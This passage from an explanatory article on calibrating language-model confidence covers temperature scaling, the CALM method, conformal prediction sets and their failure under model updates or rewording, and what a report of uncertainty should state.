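The remaining error is at most 5 points, which most users could tolerate. Two other problems are more serious. A reward for an assured tone can make the model rank answers in the wrong order, which no temperature can correct, and training may have sharpened the model by different amounts on different kinds of question.

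*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem on four preference-trained models. It tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either to similar questions or to general instruction data. It also tested its own method, CALM, which changes the model itself. The table shows the calibration errors.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, similar data | Temperature, other data | CALM, similar data | CALM, other data |
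|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted to similar questions worked well for all four models, but one fitted to other data gave worse results than no correction for two of them.

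CALM is a bilevel method, in which one optimisation runs inside another. The inner one fine-tunes the model on labelled text with the ordinary log loss, but with a separate temperature and offset for each vocabulary token. The outer one adjusts those temperatures and offsets to spread the model's predictions on held-out questions as widely as possible. The inner loss keeps the model from guessing at random. The outer step needs no labels, because it assumes that the model is overconfident and that more spread will help.

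CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models with out-of-domain data, but lost on all four with in-domain data. Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent under CALM, although Jin and colleagues emphasise that the method preserves accuracy, as it did for Vicuna and roughly did for OLMo. CALM and training with the Brier reward both require the model's weights, so only developers and people running open models can use them. Customers of a closed model do better to label a hundred or more of their own questions and fit a curve to those.

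### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to the labelled answers. It accepts that the scores may be badly calibrated and returns a set of answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score $S(x, y)$ for how poorly an answer $y$ fits a question $x$, such as 1 minus the answer's share of the samples.
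2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of $n$ labelled questions, and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 500 labelled questions and an allowed error of 10 per cent, $501 \times 0.9 = 450.9$, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. If 70 per cent of the samples for a new question give A, 20 per cent give B and 10 per cent give C, the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the set contains A and B.

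The guarantee is that

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in \hat{C}(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $Y$ is the right answer to the new question $X$ and $\hat{C}(X)$ is the set. The reasoning is short. If the new question comes from the same source as the 500 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 501 possible ranks. The chance that it ranks 451st or lower is 451/501, or 90.02 per cent. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be calibrated, or even any good.

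A poor model needs large sets to meet the guarantee. If none of a question's samples contains the right answer, that answer's score is 1, the maximum. Once this happens for more than about 10 per cent of the labelled questions, the threshold is also 1, and the set has to include every conceivable answer, so the guarantee still holds but is useless. This will often happen with a model that post-training has made confident in its wrong answers.

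The coverage guarantee is also an average over questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for 99 per cent of the easy ones and 81 per cent of the hard ones meet a 90 per cent target. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, deal with this partly by varying the threshold between groups of similar questions.

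The condition that old and new questions are interchangeable (exchangeability) fails easily for a language model behind an API. For example, a question might have two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, when the user sets the threshold at 0.85. The prediction set contains both, so it always includes the right one. The provider then switches to a version with more preference training, which moves the probabilities to 0.992 and 0.008. The second answer now scores 0.992, which is above the threshold, so it drops out of the set. If that answer is right 30 per cent of the time, as its old probability suggested, coverage on such questions falls from 100 to 70 per cent, and the user cannot detect the drop from the output.

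A change in how people phrase their questions can also break the guarantee. Xin and colleagues consider the case where the new questions are reworded and the labelled ones are not. Rewording can change the scores even when the meaning stays the same, so the two groups are no longer interchangeable. To fix this, they generate several paraphrases of every question, old and new, and combine the scores across them. This restores the guarantee if rewording a paraphrase produces the same range of wordings as rewording the original. That is a strong assumption, because paraphrasing models tend to leave their own style on a text. Still, coverage stayed close to the target in their tests on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The prediction sets were at best two to four times smaller than those based on raw probabilities. Most of the reduction came from a classifier that uses the model's internal activations,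 which customers of a closed model can't see.

### What a report of uncertainty should state

Most developers publish nothing that would help users estimate a model's uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but no report gave a calibration figure. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 remain an exception.

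They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score alongside accuracy, and that reviewers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method. This would take little extra work, because most benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong and would only need a confidence for each answer. They also want authors to say which kind of confidence they tested, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence levels it gives in its answers are not.

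The proposal is good, but if a column reports only ECE, a model can score well by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge. They still consider AUROC less useful for deployment, but it is at least as important as ECE for anyone deciding which answers to check.

Given how many settings can move an estimate, a report needs to state at least these:

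| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, provider and dates of the test | Providers replace models, sometimes under the same name |
| Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort, or that the provider fixes them | They change agreement and entropy without any change in knowledge |
| Hardware, number format and serving software, where known | Identical requests can get different answers unless inference is deterministic |
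| The score, with its prompt or its rule for grouping answers | Different scores for the same answers can disagree |
| Samples per question and number of repeated runs | They determine the standard error |
| Source and size of the labelled set, and the treatment of refusals | A correction may not carry over to other questions |
| Accuracy, a calibration measure with its bins, and AUROC | Each can look good while another is poor |

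Someone using a closed model can fill in all of this except parts of the third row. A clinic might report that it drew 20 answers per question at the provider's fixed settings in the first week of November and labelled 500 of its own patients' questions. It accepted 300 answers with agreement above 0.8, and 276 of those were right (92 per cent, give or take 3 points). A doctor can act on that report, and a colleague can repeat the test when the provider announces a new version.
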